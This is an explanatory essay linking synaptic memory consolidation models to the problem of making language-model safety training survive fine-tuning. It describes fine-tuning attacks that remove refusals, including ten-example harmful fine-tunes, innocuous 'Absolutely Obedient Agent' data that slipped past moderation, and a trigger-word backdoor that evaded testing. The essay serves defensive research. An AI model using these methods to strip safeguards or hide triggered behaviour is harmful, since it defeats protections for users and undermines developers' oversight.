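# Synaptic consolidation and the resistance of safety training to fine-tuning

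## Safety training, fine-tuning and the protection of memories

Synaptic consolidation is the set of processes by which a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, makes a recent, easily lost change in its strength last. It is one reason people can keep learning for decades without losing what they learned first. Language models have no equally dependable mechanism, and a short round of further training can undo safe behaviour that a developer trained with thousands or even millions of examples. Some machine-learning researchers have borrowed ideas from the synapse to make trained behaviour last, and they have recently tried these methods on safety training. How well this can work depends a good deal on who runs the further training.

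### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. What it has learned sits in its weights (or parameters), usually billions of numbers, each of which sets how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Training starts from random weights and needs a loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, picture the loss as a landscape with as many dimensions as there are weights, in which learning means finding a valley. Gradient descent is the usual way down. At each step the training program works out the slope of the loss at the present weights and shifts all of them slightly downhill:

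$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L(\theta)$ for the slope and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The optimiser is the part of the program that turns slopes into steps. Long steps overshoot a sharply curved valley, so the curvature of the loss limits how high the learning rate can go before training breaks down.

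Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. For a chat model, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

where $s_i$ is a standing instruction to the model, $u_i$ a user's message and $a_i$ the answer that the model is to learn. No term in the sum refers to anything the model did before. An answer that the old model would almost never give has a low probability and therefore a high loss, so the examples that most contradict earlier training also tend to push hardest on the weights.

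Safety training is mostly fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward it for the kinds of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This adds a safety disposition, a trained tendency such as refusing to help with serious harm, but it does not usually remove the knowledge that a harmful answer would use. Removing the refusals therefore does not usually require teaching the model anything new, such as chemistry. The broader term "safeguard" covers anything built into a model to prevent harmful use, whether a disposition or a deliberate gap in its knowledge.

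### Measuring how much safety a model has lost

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but it is easy to inflate. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that an automatic grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human graders.

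Their own score, StrongREJECT, uses a second language model as judge. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Refusals and gibberish both score 0. An answer with a 3 for specificity and a 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63. The average bias relative to the same human graders shrank to 0.01. The test consists of 313 requests, which the team chose so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the answers easy to grade, but it also means that a high score is good evidence that a model has stopped refusing and rather weak evidence that it could help with a very difficult task.

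Retraining can also badly damage a model's general abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least nine tenths of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that condition and let the attack maximise harmfulness alone, one model's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%. Tamper resistance here means how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights while keeping the model useful.

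### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download and retrain. They then gave each model 330 new requests from eleven categories that the companies' own policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps of gradient descent, because the program went through the examples five times and used all ten in each step.

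Another ten examples contained nothing harmful. They showed the model taking the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carrying out innocent instructions, such as writing something funny about cats. After ten passes through these examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0% to 87.3%. None of the moderation tools the team tried flagged the data.

The team also fine-tuned both models on one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, as a customer with no bad intentions might. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

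These models are old, and OpenAI knew of the results before publication. But the weakness has persisted in later models. Hossain and colleagues could raise the StrongREJECT score of each of 21 open-weight models above 0.74.

### How a synapse holds on to a change

Brains, too, store memories largely in the strength of connections. A synapse passes a signal from one neuron to the next, and experience makes it stronger or weaker. Classic network models describe a synapse by a single number, much like a weight. Zenke and Laborieux contrast this with real synapses, whose elaborate chemistry gives them a hidden state, meaning internal variables other than strength that govern how the strength will change. Two synapses of equal strength can therefore respond quite differently to the same experience.

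The best-studied change of this sort is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after a burst of activity. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term potentiation*, trace the field to two 1973 papers, one on anaesthetised rabbits and the other on awake ones. Both papers left open whether animals use the effect in ordinary life. Later work has tied it closely to memory. In rats, it can last for at least a year.

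Most potentiation does not last nearly so long. *Interplay of hippocampal long-term potentiation and long-term depression in enabling memory representations* (Hagena and Manahan-Vaughan, 2024) distinguishes two forms in a much-studied part of the rodent hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on. The short form fades within 30 to 90 minutes. The late form lasts more than eight hours and requires the cell to read out genes and build new proteins. This process is synaptic consolidation, which *The mysteries of remote memory* places in the first few hours after learning. On the leading account, described in *Synapses tagged, memories kept* (Bin Ibrahim, Wang and Sajikumar, 2024), activity leaves a temporary tag on a synapse, and the tag captures the products that make the change last. The cell may produce these before or after the stimulation that set the tag, according to *The how and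 why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP*. The strength of a change and its durability are separate quantities, which matters particularly for the comparison with artificial networks. According to *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture*, repeating the stimulation makes the change at an individual synapse last longer but does not make it bigger.

In metaplasticity, a synapse's history alters how readily it changes. *Regulation of hippocampal synaptic plasticity thresholds* reports a clear case in slices of rat brain. Stimulation at one pulse a second normally weakens the synapses, but it did not when the experimenters had applied a burst at a hundred pulses a second an hour earlier.

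These mechanisms address what neuroscientists call the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that stores everything in the same connections must change them to learn anything new, but must also keep them stable enough to retain what it has learned. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) treats two well-known failures as opposite ends of one scale. The first is catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of an earlier task when a network trains on a new one, and the second is entrenchment, in which the earliest lessons are so firmly fixed that later ones have little effect. Safety training aims to entrench a model's disposition a little while keeping everything else plastic, which is harder than achieving either alone.

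### Who controls the training

Much of the writing on this subject conflates three situations that differ in who controls the data, the loss and the optimiser.

| Situation | Data | Loss and optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental erosion by harmless data | A user with an ordinary task | The provider, or a user who follows a standard recipe |
| Poisoned data in owner-run fine-tuning | An attacker, wholly or in part | The provider |
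| Attacker-run fine-tuning of open weights | The attacker | The attacker |

Safety training can erode by accident, as when a business fine-tunes a model on its own material and the model's refusals weaken. Nobody involved wants this, so whoever runs the training, whether a provider or someone with a downloaded copy, has good reason to accept a protective measure if it adds little burden.

In owner-run fine-tuning, the provider controls the training procedure and the user supplies only data. On OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting users could change was the number of passes. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that such services bring the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, and the ten-example attack supports this. The provider still has some strong defences. It can add terms to the loss or mix in safety examples, which is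 a form of rehearsal. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, compared with 1.8% originally. The provider can also test the finished model and decline to serve it. Testing can miss harmful behaviour, however, as the same team trained a version with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain requests but 63.3% when three trigger words followed the request.

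An attacker who holds the weights faces none of these controls. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act (before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards) and observe that only those applied before release can be used for open-weight models, because the developer cannot enforce the others on someone else's computer.

### Forgetting and removal

The table shows only who holds the controls. To understand what the training does to the disposition, it is useful to distinguish forgetting from removal.

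Forgetting is interference from unrelated learning. Zenke and Laborieux illustrate it with a network that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and drops to near chance on the zeros and ones. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns all ten digits when training mixes them, but training on one task after the other doesn't reach weights that work for both. Protection can therefore reduce forgetting with little harm to new learning, for instance by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most to the earlier task, as elastic weight consolidation does.

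Removal is training aimed against the disposition itself. The model was first trained to refuse a request and is now trained to answer it, so no setting of the weights can satisfy both objectives. A protective measure therefore has to make the new training fail. A provider that controls the training procedure can arrange this, but an attacker who controls it will try to make the new training succeed.

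In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured both forgetting and removal in a Llama-2 model that they had safety-trained themselves. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, the attack success rate was 66.0% for school mathematics but only 6.2% for film reviews. When they made one example in ten harmful, the rates rose to 76.7% and 78.3%. It seems that forgetting depends heavily on what the new task disturbs, while removal works about equally well whatever harmless data is mixed with the harmful examples.

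The two are harder to separate than those numbers might lead one to think. Qi and colleagues proposed both catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible reasons why harmless data weakens refusals, but did not settle the question. Alpaca consists of instructions that the model learns to carry out. Training on a thousand examples of compliance may amount to a mild form of removal, even if they are all about recipes or grammar, and the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" seems to be a more concentrated form of the same training.

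In a living synapse, the same tissue holds both the connection's strength and the rule for changing it. An artificial network's weights are stored in a file, while the rule is in the training program, supplied by whoever does the training. The entrenchment that Mermillod and colleagues studied shows how much the rule can matter. In the older networks they simulated, each unit's output follows an S-shaped curve, and training multiplies the error by the slope of that curve. Once a unit is well trained, it sits on a flat part of the curve where the slope is close to zero, so the weights barely move even when the error is as large as it can be. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope, a one-line edit to the training program, made the advantage of early lessons disappear in their simulations, although an earlier study by other researchers had still found the advantage with such a constant.

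A developer could publish a model with a record of which weights matter most for safety, but an attacker could ignore the record when fine-tuning the model. This raises the question of which mechanisms that protect a memory in a synapse can be stored in a file of weights.

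## Mathematical models of synapses that keep old memories

In the best models of how synapses keep old memories while storing new ones, the protection depends on each synapse's hidden state and on the rule that links this state to the synapse's strength. Copying only the strengths therefore loses the protection. The models also assume that later learning is random with respect to the old memory, which is a reasonable first guess for everyday experience but a poor one for training designed to remove a disposition.

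### Measuring the lifetime of a memory

The standard test imagines $N$ synapses that store one memory after another at a steady rate. To store a memory means to strengthen some of the synapses and weaken the rest, and a coin toss decides which, separately for each synapse and each memory. The theorist then picks one memory and follows it. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, define its signal as the overlap between the changes that stored it and the strengths that the synapses have now:

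$$\text{signal}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_1 s_1(t) + d_2 s_2(t) + \dots + d_N s_N(t)}{N}\right]$$

Here $d_j$ is the change, +1 or −1, that the memory prescribed for synapse $j$ at time 0, and $s_j(t)$ is the strength of that synapse at time $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the random memories that could have come before or after. If a memory prescribed +1, −1, +1 and +1 for four synapses and they still have those values, the overlap is 1. If one has flipped, the overlap is 0.5.

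Other memories disturb the overlap because some of their changes agree or disagree with the tracked memory by chance. The noise is the standard deviation of these chance effects. The memory's lifetime is the time until the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1. This threshold is arbitrary, but theorists mostly care about how the lifetime grows with $N$, which a different threshold would not change. Since every younger memory has a higher ratio, the lifetime also determines how many memories the system can hold at once.

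These results assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse exactly. A neuron has access only to the synapses on its own branches, so Zenke and Laborieux treat the resulting lifetimes as upper bounds. A detectable trace may also be too weak to be useful. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, points out that a simple classifier whose signal-to-noise ratio is only just above the threshold can recognise the inputs it learned from, but not necessarily degraded versions of them. Refusals have to work on requests that weren't in the training data. An ideal observer could therefore still detect a trace of safety training in a model's weights after the model had stopped refusing.

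### Why simple synapses forget quickly

If a synapse's strength has no limits, each memory can add +1 or −1 to it. The tracked memory's contribution never goes away, so its signal stays at 1, but noise from later memories grows. After $t$ further memories, each synapse has taken $t$ random steps, and averaging over $N$ synapses leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t/N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $\sqrt{N/t}$, which falls to 1 after about $N$ memories.

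This excellent result depends on synapses being able to grow stronger or weaker without limit, but Fusi cites an estimate that real synapses have no more than 26 distinguishable strengths. He recounts that the problem came to light in the early 1990s, when a project led by Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network out of transistors. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could hardly store anything.

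The simplest bounded synapse is a switch with two strengths, weak and strong. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, let $r$ be the rate of events that could change a synapse and $q$ the probability that such an event does change it. A changed switch holds no information about its earlier state, so each event destroys a fraction $q$ of whatever remains of the tracked memory. The decay is exponential:

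$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qrt}, \qquad t_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{qr}$$

With $q = 1$ the memory starts out strong, at $\sqrt{N}$, but its lifetime grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The team estimated that $r$ is about one event every five seconds for neurons that fire at random twice a second. At that rate a memory lasts about 30 seconds with a million synapses and about a minute with a billion.

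A small $q$ makes the switch slow to change, which lengthens the memory's lifetime. The lifetime is greatest when $q = e/\sqrt{N}$ (with $e \approx 2.7$). With this $q$, it grows as $\sqrt{N}$, and a million synapses keep a memory for roughly half an hour. But the memory is faint from the start, an example of the stability-plasticity dilemma, with an initial signal-to-noise ratio of only about 2.7 however many synapses take part.

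Giving each synapse $m$ levels of strength can lengthen the lifetime by a factor of $m^2$, but the lifetime still grows only logarithmically with $N$. Most of the gain from the extra levels disappears if strengthening and weakening are not well balanced.

### The cascade model

Fusi and colleagues kept the two strengths and gave the synapse a hidden state. Behind each strength lies a row of $n$ states, the cascade, and the deeper a synapse sits in it the less readily it changes. An event that favours the opposite strength flips a synapse in state $i$ with probability

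$$q_i = 2^{-(i-1)}$$

apart from a small adjustment for the deepest state. A synapse in the top state always flips, one in the second state flips half the time, and one in the fifth flips one time in sixteen. Wherever it started, it lands in the top state of the opposite cascade, where it is fully plastic again. An event that favours the strength the synapse already has cannot make it any stronger or weaker. Instead it may push the synapse one state deeper, and the probability of this also halves with each level. This is metaplasticity in a very simple form.

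At any moment, some synapses in the population take up a new memory immediately, while others hold on to an old one. The sum of many exponential decays with widely different speeds looks like a power law. In the team's simulations, the signal fell as $t^{-3/4}$, so a memory's lifetime grew as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of synapses. They roughly estimated that a million synapses would keep a memory for about 14 hours, and a billion for almost 60 days.

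That estimate leaves out constant factors. The formula the team fitted to its simulations includes one, which reduces the lifetime to a little over an hour for a million synapses with 15 states per cascade. This is still about a hundred times as long as with the fast switch, but the memory starts out about a sixth as strong, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 160 instead of 1,000.

The exact probabilities matter little. A computer search that began with random values found no set that outperformed the cascade at every size from a hundred to a hundred million synapses, and the gains at particular sizes were at most about 30%. Each synapse's ability to move between fast and slow states matters more. A mixed population, in which every synapse has its own fixed $q$, performed clearly worse because repeated strengthening did not make a synapse harder to weaken.

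Moving memories within a mixed population can also improve it. Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, arranged simple switches in stages from fast to slow and had each stage copy part of its content to the next. Memory lifetimes grew in proportion to the number of stages. The stages represent brain regions, and the copying runs in one direction only.

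### The Benna-Fusi model

Benna and Fusi put a similar transfer inside the single synapse and let it run both ways. The synapse has $m$ variables, $u_1$ to $u_m$. The first is its strength, and the others are hidden. Each is linked to its neighbours:

$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) - g_{k,k+1}\,(u_k - u_{k+1})$$

The first variable has no left neighbour and receives the input instead, +1 for strengthening and −1 for weakening. The last variable decays very slowly towards zero.

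Benna and Fusi explain the equation with a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in beaker $k$, measured from its resting point, is $u_k$. The beaker has area $C_k$, and the tube to the next beaker has width $g_{k,k+1}$. Strengthening the synapse corresponds to pouring liquid into the first beaker, and weakening it corresponds to taking some out. The levels then even out, more slowly where the beakers are larger and the tubes narrower.

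If all the beakers and tubes are the same size, the liquid spreads along the row as heat spreads along a rod. After a time $t$ it covers a length proportional to $\sqrt{t}$. The amount of liquid stays the same, so the level in the first beaker falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$. This decay is usefully slow, but it lasts only until the liquid reaches the end of the row. A memory that is to last $T$ steps therefore needs about $\sqrt{T}$ beakers, which is more than any synapse could have.

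The remedy is to merge beakers, first two, then four, then eight, so that each one in the new row is twice as large as the one before. Now a handful is enough, but liquid crosses the big beakers too easily and the decay speeds up to $1/t$. Halving the width of each successive tube slows it down again. The final settings are

$$C_k = 2^{k-1}, \qquad g_{k,k+1} = 2^{-k-2}$$

The natural timescale of beaker $k$ is its area divided by the width of its outgoing tube, or $2^{2k+1}$ steps, so each beaker is four times slower than the one before it. The twelfth beaker has a timescale of about 34 million steps. If a new memory arrives every minute, a rate Benna and Fusi use only as an illustration, this is about 64 years.

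A decay of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is about as slow as a power law can be here. The present strength is the sum of all past changes, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks with age, and its variance is the sum of the squares of those factors. For $1/\sqrt{t}$ the squares are $1/t$, and their sum grows only with the logarithm of time. With any slower power law, the sum would grow much faster and the strength would leave its permitted range. The slow leak at the end of the row keeps the sum finite, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{N/(t \log T)}$, where $T$ is the longest timescale, and a lifetime of about $N/\log N$.

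*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) compares the models by the same measures. The entries below omit constant factors, and those for the cascade model are slightly less favorable than the 2005 fit.

| Synapse | Decay of the signal | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strength | None, but the noise grows | Falls as memories accumulate | $N$ |
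| Two strengths, fast | Exponential | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\log N$ |
| Two strengths, slow | Exponential | Constant | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Cascade | $1/t$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ |
| Benna-Fusi | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ | $N/\log N$ |

For a human brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, Benna and Fusi put the gain over a $\sqrt{N}$ lifetime at a factor of almost ten million.

The variables do not have to be precise. In simulations, 35 to 40 levels were enough for each variable, and two were enough for the slowest. The model also tolerated large random errors in the tube sizes, but it was much more sensitive to an imbalance between strengthening and weakening. Even fairly small imbalances significantly lowered the whole signal-to-noise curve, though the decay kept its shape.

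One simulation comes close to what a developer would want from safety training. Benna and Fusi gave one model synapse 5 strengthening events followed by one weakening event, and a second synapse 50 strengthening events followed by two weakening events. They chose these numbers so that both synapses ended up at about the same strength. The weakening lasted in the first synapse but was temporary in the second, because the long run of strengthening had filled the hidden beakers and liquid flowed back from them into the first beaker.

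### An example with two beakers

A hypothetical synapse with two beakers shows how this works. The fast beaker has an area of 1, and its level sets the synapse's strength. The slow beaker has an area of 9 and is hidden. Neither beaker leaks, and both levels are at +1, so together they hold 1 + 9 = 10 units of liquid above the resting point.

Pushing the strength to −1 now takes 2 units out of the fast beaker, leaving 8 in total. The levels then even out over a total area of 10, and the strength recovers to 0.8.

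For the system to settle at −1, both beakers have to reach −1, which means removing 20 units to bring the total from +10 to −10. The amount is the same whether we remove it all at once or hold the fast beaker at −1 until the slow one has drained to that level. In the second case, 2 units come out of the fast beaker at the start and the other 18 come from the slow beaker through the tube.

Suppose instead that someone copies only the fast variable, which is all that an ordinary list of connection strengths contains, and pushes the copy to −1. The copy has no slow beaker to refill it, so it stays at −1, and reversing the strength takes 2 units instead of 20.

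Adding the slow level to the file would not be enough, because the recovery comes from the flow between the beakers. In a neural network, that flow would be a step in the training program, which an attacker can leave out.

Benna and Fusi also mention a variant in which several variables together determine a synapse's strength. A network built that way would need its slow variables to run, so anyone copying the network would have to include them. But the slow variables would then be ordinary weights, and whoever wrote the training program could apply gradient descent to them directly, at any learning rate.

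### Random and opposed overwriting

All the lifetimes in the table depend on the assumption that synaptic changes are random, like coin tosses. Benna and Fusi defend this assumption by arguing that a brain probably removes what it already knows from new information before storing it, so what remains should look random. They also list the assumption as a limit of their theory, since synapses on the same neuron tend to change together. Fusi calls correlations over time "highly disruptive" and connects them with catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, Zenke and Laborieux suggest that the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks because the updates there are not balanced and the memories are not independent.

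How long a memory lasts depends heavily on whether later memories are random. With simple synapses whose strength has no limits, it takes about $N$ random memories to hide the trace of an earlier one. But a single memory can remove the whole signal if it is the exact opposite of the tracked memory, with −1 wherever that had +1 and +1 wherever it had −1, because the two sum to zero at every synapse.

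In an intermediate case, every later memory has a small overlap of $-c$ with the tracked one. Each removes $c$ from the signal, which reaches zero after $1/c$ memories. In a system of a million synapses, two random memories typically overlap by about 0.001 in either direction. Canceling the signal takes a million such memories if the direction varies, but only a thousand if the overlap is always against the tracked memory, even though no single one looks unusual.

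This could partly explain why harmless instruction data weakens refusals, if each example of compliance pushes the model slightly away from refusing. The ten-example attack of Qi and colleagues is hard to explain as random interference in any case, because five steps of gradient descent removed many refusals from Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has about seven billion weights. Comparing the number of steps with the number of weights is loose, since a language model's weights are far from independent and its behaviour is not an ideal observer, but the gap is very large.

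If each memory alters only a small fraction of the synapses, random memories seldom alter the same ones. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* names this sparse storage as one of two ways to extend memory lifetimes, along with complex synapses. Sparse storage does not protect an old memory from an opposed one, however, because the opposed memory alters exactly the synapses that the old one used.

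### What the models imply about deliberate overwriting

None of these papers simulates an attack on a trained disposition, so any conclusion about such an attack is an inference from their models' equations.

In the Benna-Fusi model, a single opposite memory outweighs a single older one. The equations are linear as long as no variable reaches its limit, so the traces add. If a memory is stored at step 0 and its exact opposite at step 100, then by step 200 the older trace has shrunk to $1/\sqrt{200}$, about 0.07, and the newer one to $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.10. The sum therefore has the sign of the newer memory, and it fades with time but never changes back.

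Repetition protects a memory in this model. Over any period shorter than the longest timescale, the total amount of liquid, $\sum_k C_k u_k$, tracks the sum of all past inputs. Lastingly reversing a memory that was stored a thousand times therefore takes about a thousand opposing events of the same size. Likewise, the two-beaker synapse took 10 units to fill to +1, so it takes 10 to bring it back to zero and 10 more to reach −1. This protection is limited because the beakers can overflow. Benna and Fusi found that strengthening events in quick succession could push a variable to its limit, after which further repetition was partly wasted.

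The cascade model resists reversal in a similar way. A synapse in the top state needs an average of 15 events in the same direction to reach the fifth state, and from there an average of 16 in the opposite direction to flip. A population of synapses flips gradually. If the strong synapses are spread evenly over ten states, 16 opposing events in a row flip slightly more than half of them, while the deepest take hundreds. As opposing events continue, the flipped synapses move deeper into the opposite cascade, so the mechanism would in time protect an attacker's change as well as it had protected the owner's.

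*Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* (Iigaya, 2016) tested cascade synapses on a task much closer to deliberate reversal than the coin tosses were. A simulated network learned from rewards to choose between two options, one of which paid off far more often. At some point the payoffs switched. The time the network needed to change its preference grew in proportion to how long the earlier arrangement had lasted. This fits the arithmetic above, in which reversing a change takes about as much learning as making it.

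This slowness is a defect for an animal, so Iigaya added a second system that compares recent rewards with rewards over a longer period. When the difference is much larger than usual, the system makes the cascade synapses more likely to change. With this addition, the time to adapt no longer depended on the length of the earlier period. The protection therefore lasted only while nothing raised the synapses' plasticity, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model can raise the learning rate.

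The owner can also benefit from control over plasticity. Fusi and colleagues suggest that a chemical signal released under stress could raise to nearly 1 the probability that a synapse moves deeper into the cascade, so that one dramatic experience leaves a lasting memory. A synapse would then reach the eighth state after 7 events, and flipping it would take a run of 128 opposing events on average. This would give whoever trains first an advantage, but only if the second trainer cannot alter the flipping probabilities.

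A provider that runs the fine-tuning can meet this condition by keeping the slow variables on its own computers, applying the flow between the beakers at every step and letting the levels settle before it serves the model. A customer who supplies ten harmful examples would then be in the same position as the person who took out 2 units. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the flow. Even with the flow, they can save the file as soon as the strength reaches −1, and it will stay there because nothing flows between beakers in a stored file.

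The recovery happens regardless of what the fine-tuning teaches, so it can also work against the provider. If an honest customer's task requires the strength to be −1, the slow beaker still pulls it back to 0.8. The models avoid this problem on average because random memories rarely concentrate on the same synapses in the same direction, but fine-tuning for a real task often does. A provider would have to find out which weights the safety disposition depends on and fill the slow beakers only there, which is roughly what importance weighting attempts in artificial networks.

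## Animal experiments on protecting and erasing memories

In models of the synapse, an old memory survives because some synapses become hard to change. Experiments on mice support this idea fairly well, since a learned skill can survive months of ordinary experience. But researchers have also erased consolidated memories, either by acting on the synapses that learning had just strengthened or by giving a drug just after an animal recalled what it had learned.

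### Spines that outlast learning

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. A spine tends to grow when its synapse strengthens and shrink when it weakens, so researchers can partly follow learning under a microscope. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, repeatedly imaged the same spines in living mice as they learned to run on an accelerating rotating rod, the rotarod. Two days of training increased spine formation by about 5–7% in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimbs. Running a similar distance on a slow rod did not. After those two days, more of the same training didn't increase spine formation, but learning to run backwards did.

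More than three quarters of the new spines vanished within another two weeks, though more survived if training continued. The skill seems to depend on the new spines that survive. After a week, a mouse's running speed correlated very strongly (0.93) with the share of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still there, but not with the total number of new spines (−0.13). Speed also correlated strongly with the loss of older spines, so the mice apparently lost some existing connections in learning the skill.

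A few new spines lasted much longer. Two of 42 survived for at least three months in the motor cortex, and two of 50 for at least five months in the area that processes touch from the whiskers. To fit the whisker data, Yang and colleagues needed three groups of new spines, with average lifetimes of about 1.5 days, one to two months and more than six years. The last figure is an extrapolation, since a mouse lives about three years. It also applies to only 0.8% of each day's new spines. Still, the cascade and Benna-Fusi models rely on this kind of spread in timescales. The effect of continued training also suggests that a spine can move from a short-lived group to a longer-lived one.

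The team also tested a memory directly by training one-month-old mice for a week and testing them again at four months, when about 30% of the spines from the first month had disappeared. The mice still clearly outperformed untrained ones. However, the researchers counted spines in general and could not tell which ones the skill depended on. Also, nothing in the intervening months taught the mice to run badly, so the skill had to survive only ordinary interference.

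### Separate branches for separate tasks

A brain can also protect a memory by storing the next one elsewhere. Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan of New York University trained mice to run forwards and backwards on a treadmill and recorded calcium spikes, brief surges of calcium in the dendrites that help strengthen or weaken synapses. According to Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning* (2015), the two tasks produced completely separate patterns of spikes. When the researchers switched off a type of cell that controls where the spikes arise, the patterns broke down and the mice forgot what they had just learned.

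It is uncertain how common this separation is. *The dendritic engram* (Kastellakis, Tasciotti and colleagues, 2023) cites supporting evidence from fear learning, in which the new spines for one sound clustered on short stretches of dendrite, apart from those for another sound. But it acknowledges that most calcium-imaging studies find activity in the dendrites highly correlated with activity in the cell body, which is hard to reconcile with branches that work alone. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* raises a similar doubt about its own recordings from mice, saying that most of the dendritic activity probably coincided with events across all or half of the dendritic tree.

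Separation helps only if the new lesson can be stored in different synapses. Learning to run backwards adds a skill and leaves the old one useful, but an attack on a model's refusals trains the model to give the opposite response to the same requests.

### Molecules that maintain a memory

Tagging and capture explains how a change at a synapse begins to last, but it does not fully explain how the change can persist for months while cells continually replace their proteins. One candidate for maintaining the change is PKM-zeta, an enzyme that stays active without further signals once a cell has made it. On one account, a second protein, KIBRA, holds the enzyme at strengthened synapses. PKM-zeta cannot be the whole explanation, because mice bred without it still form lasting memories. *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory* (Lv, Liu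 and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that extra PKM-zeta strengthened memories long after they had formed, which is unexpected if consolidation simply fixes a memory at one strength.

Their own experiments suggest that opposing processes set the level. They gave mice a single shock in a chamber and later measured how much the animals froze, a sign of fear, when put back in it. The memory held steady for a week and had faded by day 14. Training raised the activity of Rac1, a protein that reshapes a cell's internal skeleton, from the first day until about the eleventh. It also raised the amount of α2-chimaerin, which inhibits Rac1, for about a week. Daily doses of a drug that blocks Rac1, starting two days after training, strengthened the memory, but the gain required continued treatment.

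Mice that received three shocks rather than one showed stronger fear that stayed stable for all 36 days of testing, and their Rac1 activity fell instead of rising. More training therefore seems to have changed how the memory was stored as well as the strength of the response, much as repeated strengthening does in the synapse models.

### Removing a skill with light

The spine counts show only a correlation between lasting spines and lasting skills. Testing whether a memory depends on particular spines requires altering only those spines. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues did this in 2015. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes the method.

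The team gave mice a gene for an artificial protein that collects in spines that have recently formed or grown. The protein contains a form of Rac1 that shrinks these spines when blue light activates it, while neighbouring unlabelled spines keep their size. The mice trained on the rotarod and improved. Blue light on the motor cortex then disrupted the improvement, and the mice that had learned the most lost the most. The light had no such effect on control mice without the protein.

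The effect was specific to the task. Shrinking spines labelled during a different exercise, on a beam, left the rotarod skill intact, although both skills use the same region of cortex. More than half of the spines that the beam exercise strengthened had not been strengthened by rotarod training. Mice that trained on the rotarod again after the erasure strengthened the same subset of spines as before, so the light had removed the skill but not whatever caused the task to strengthen those spines.

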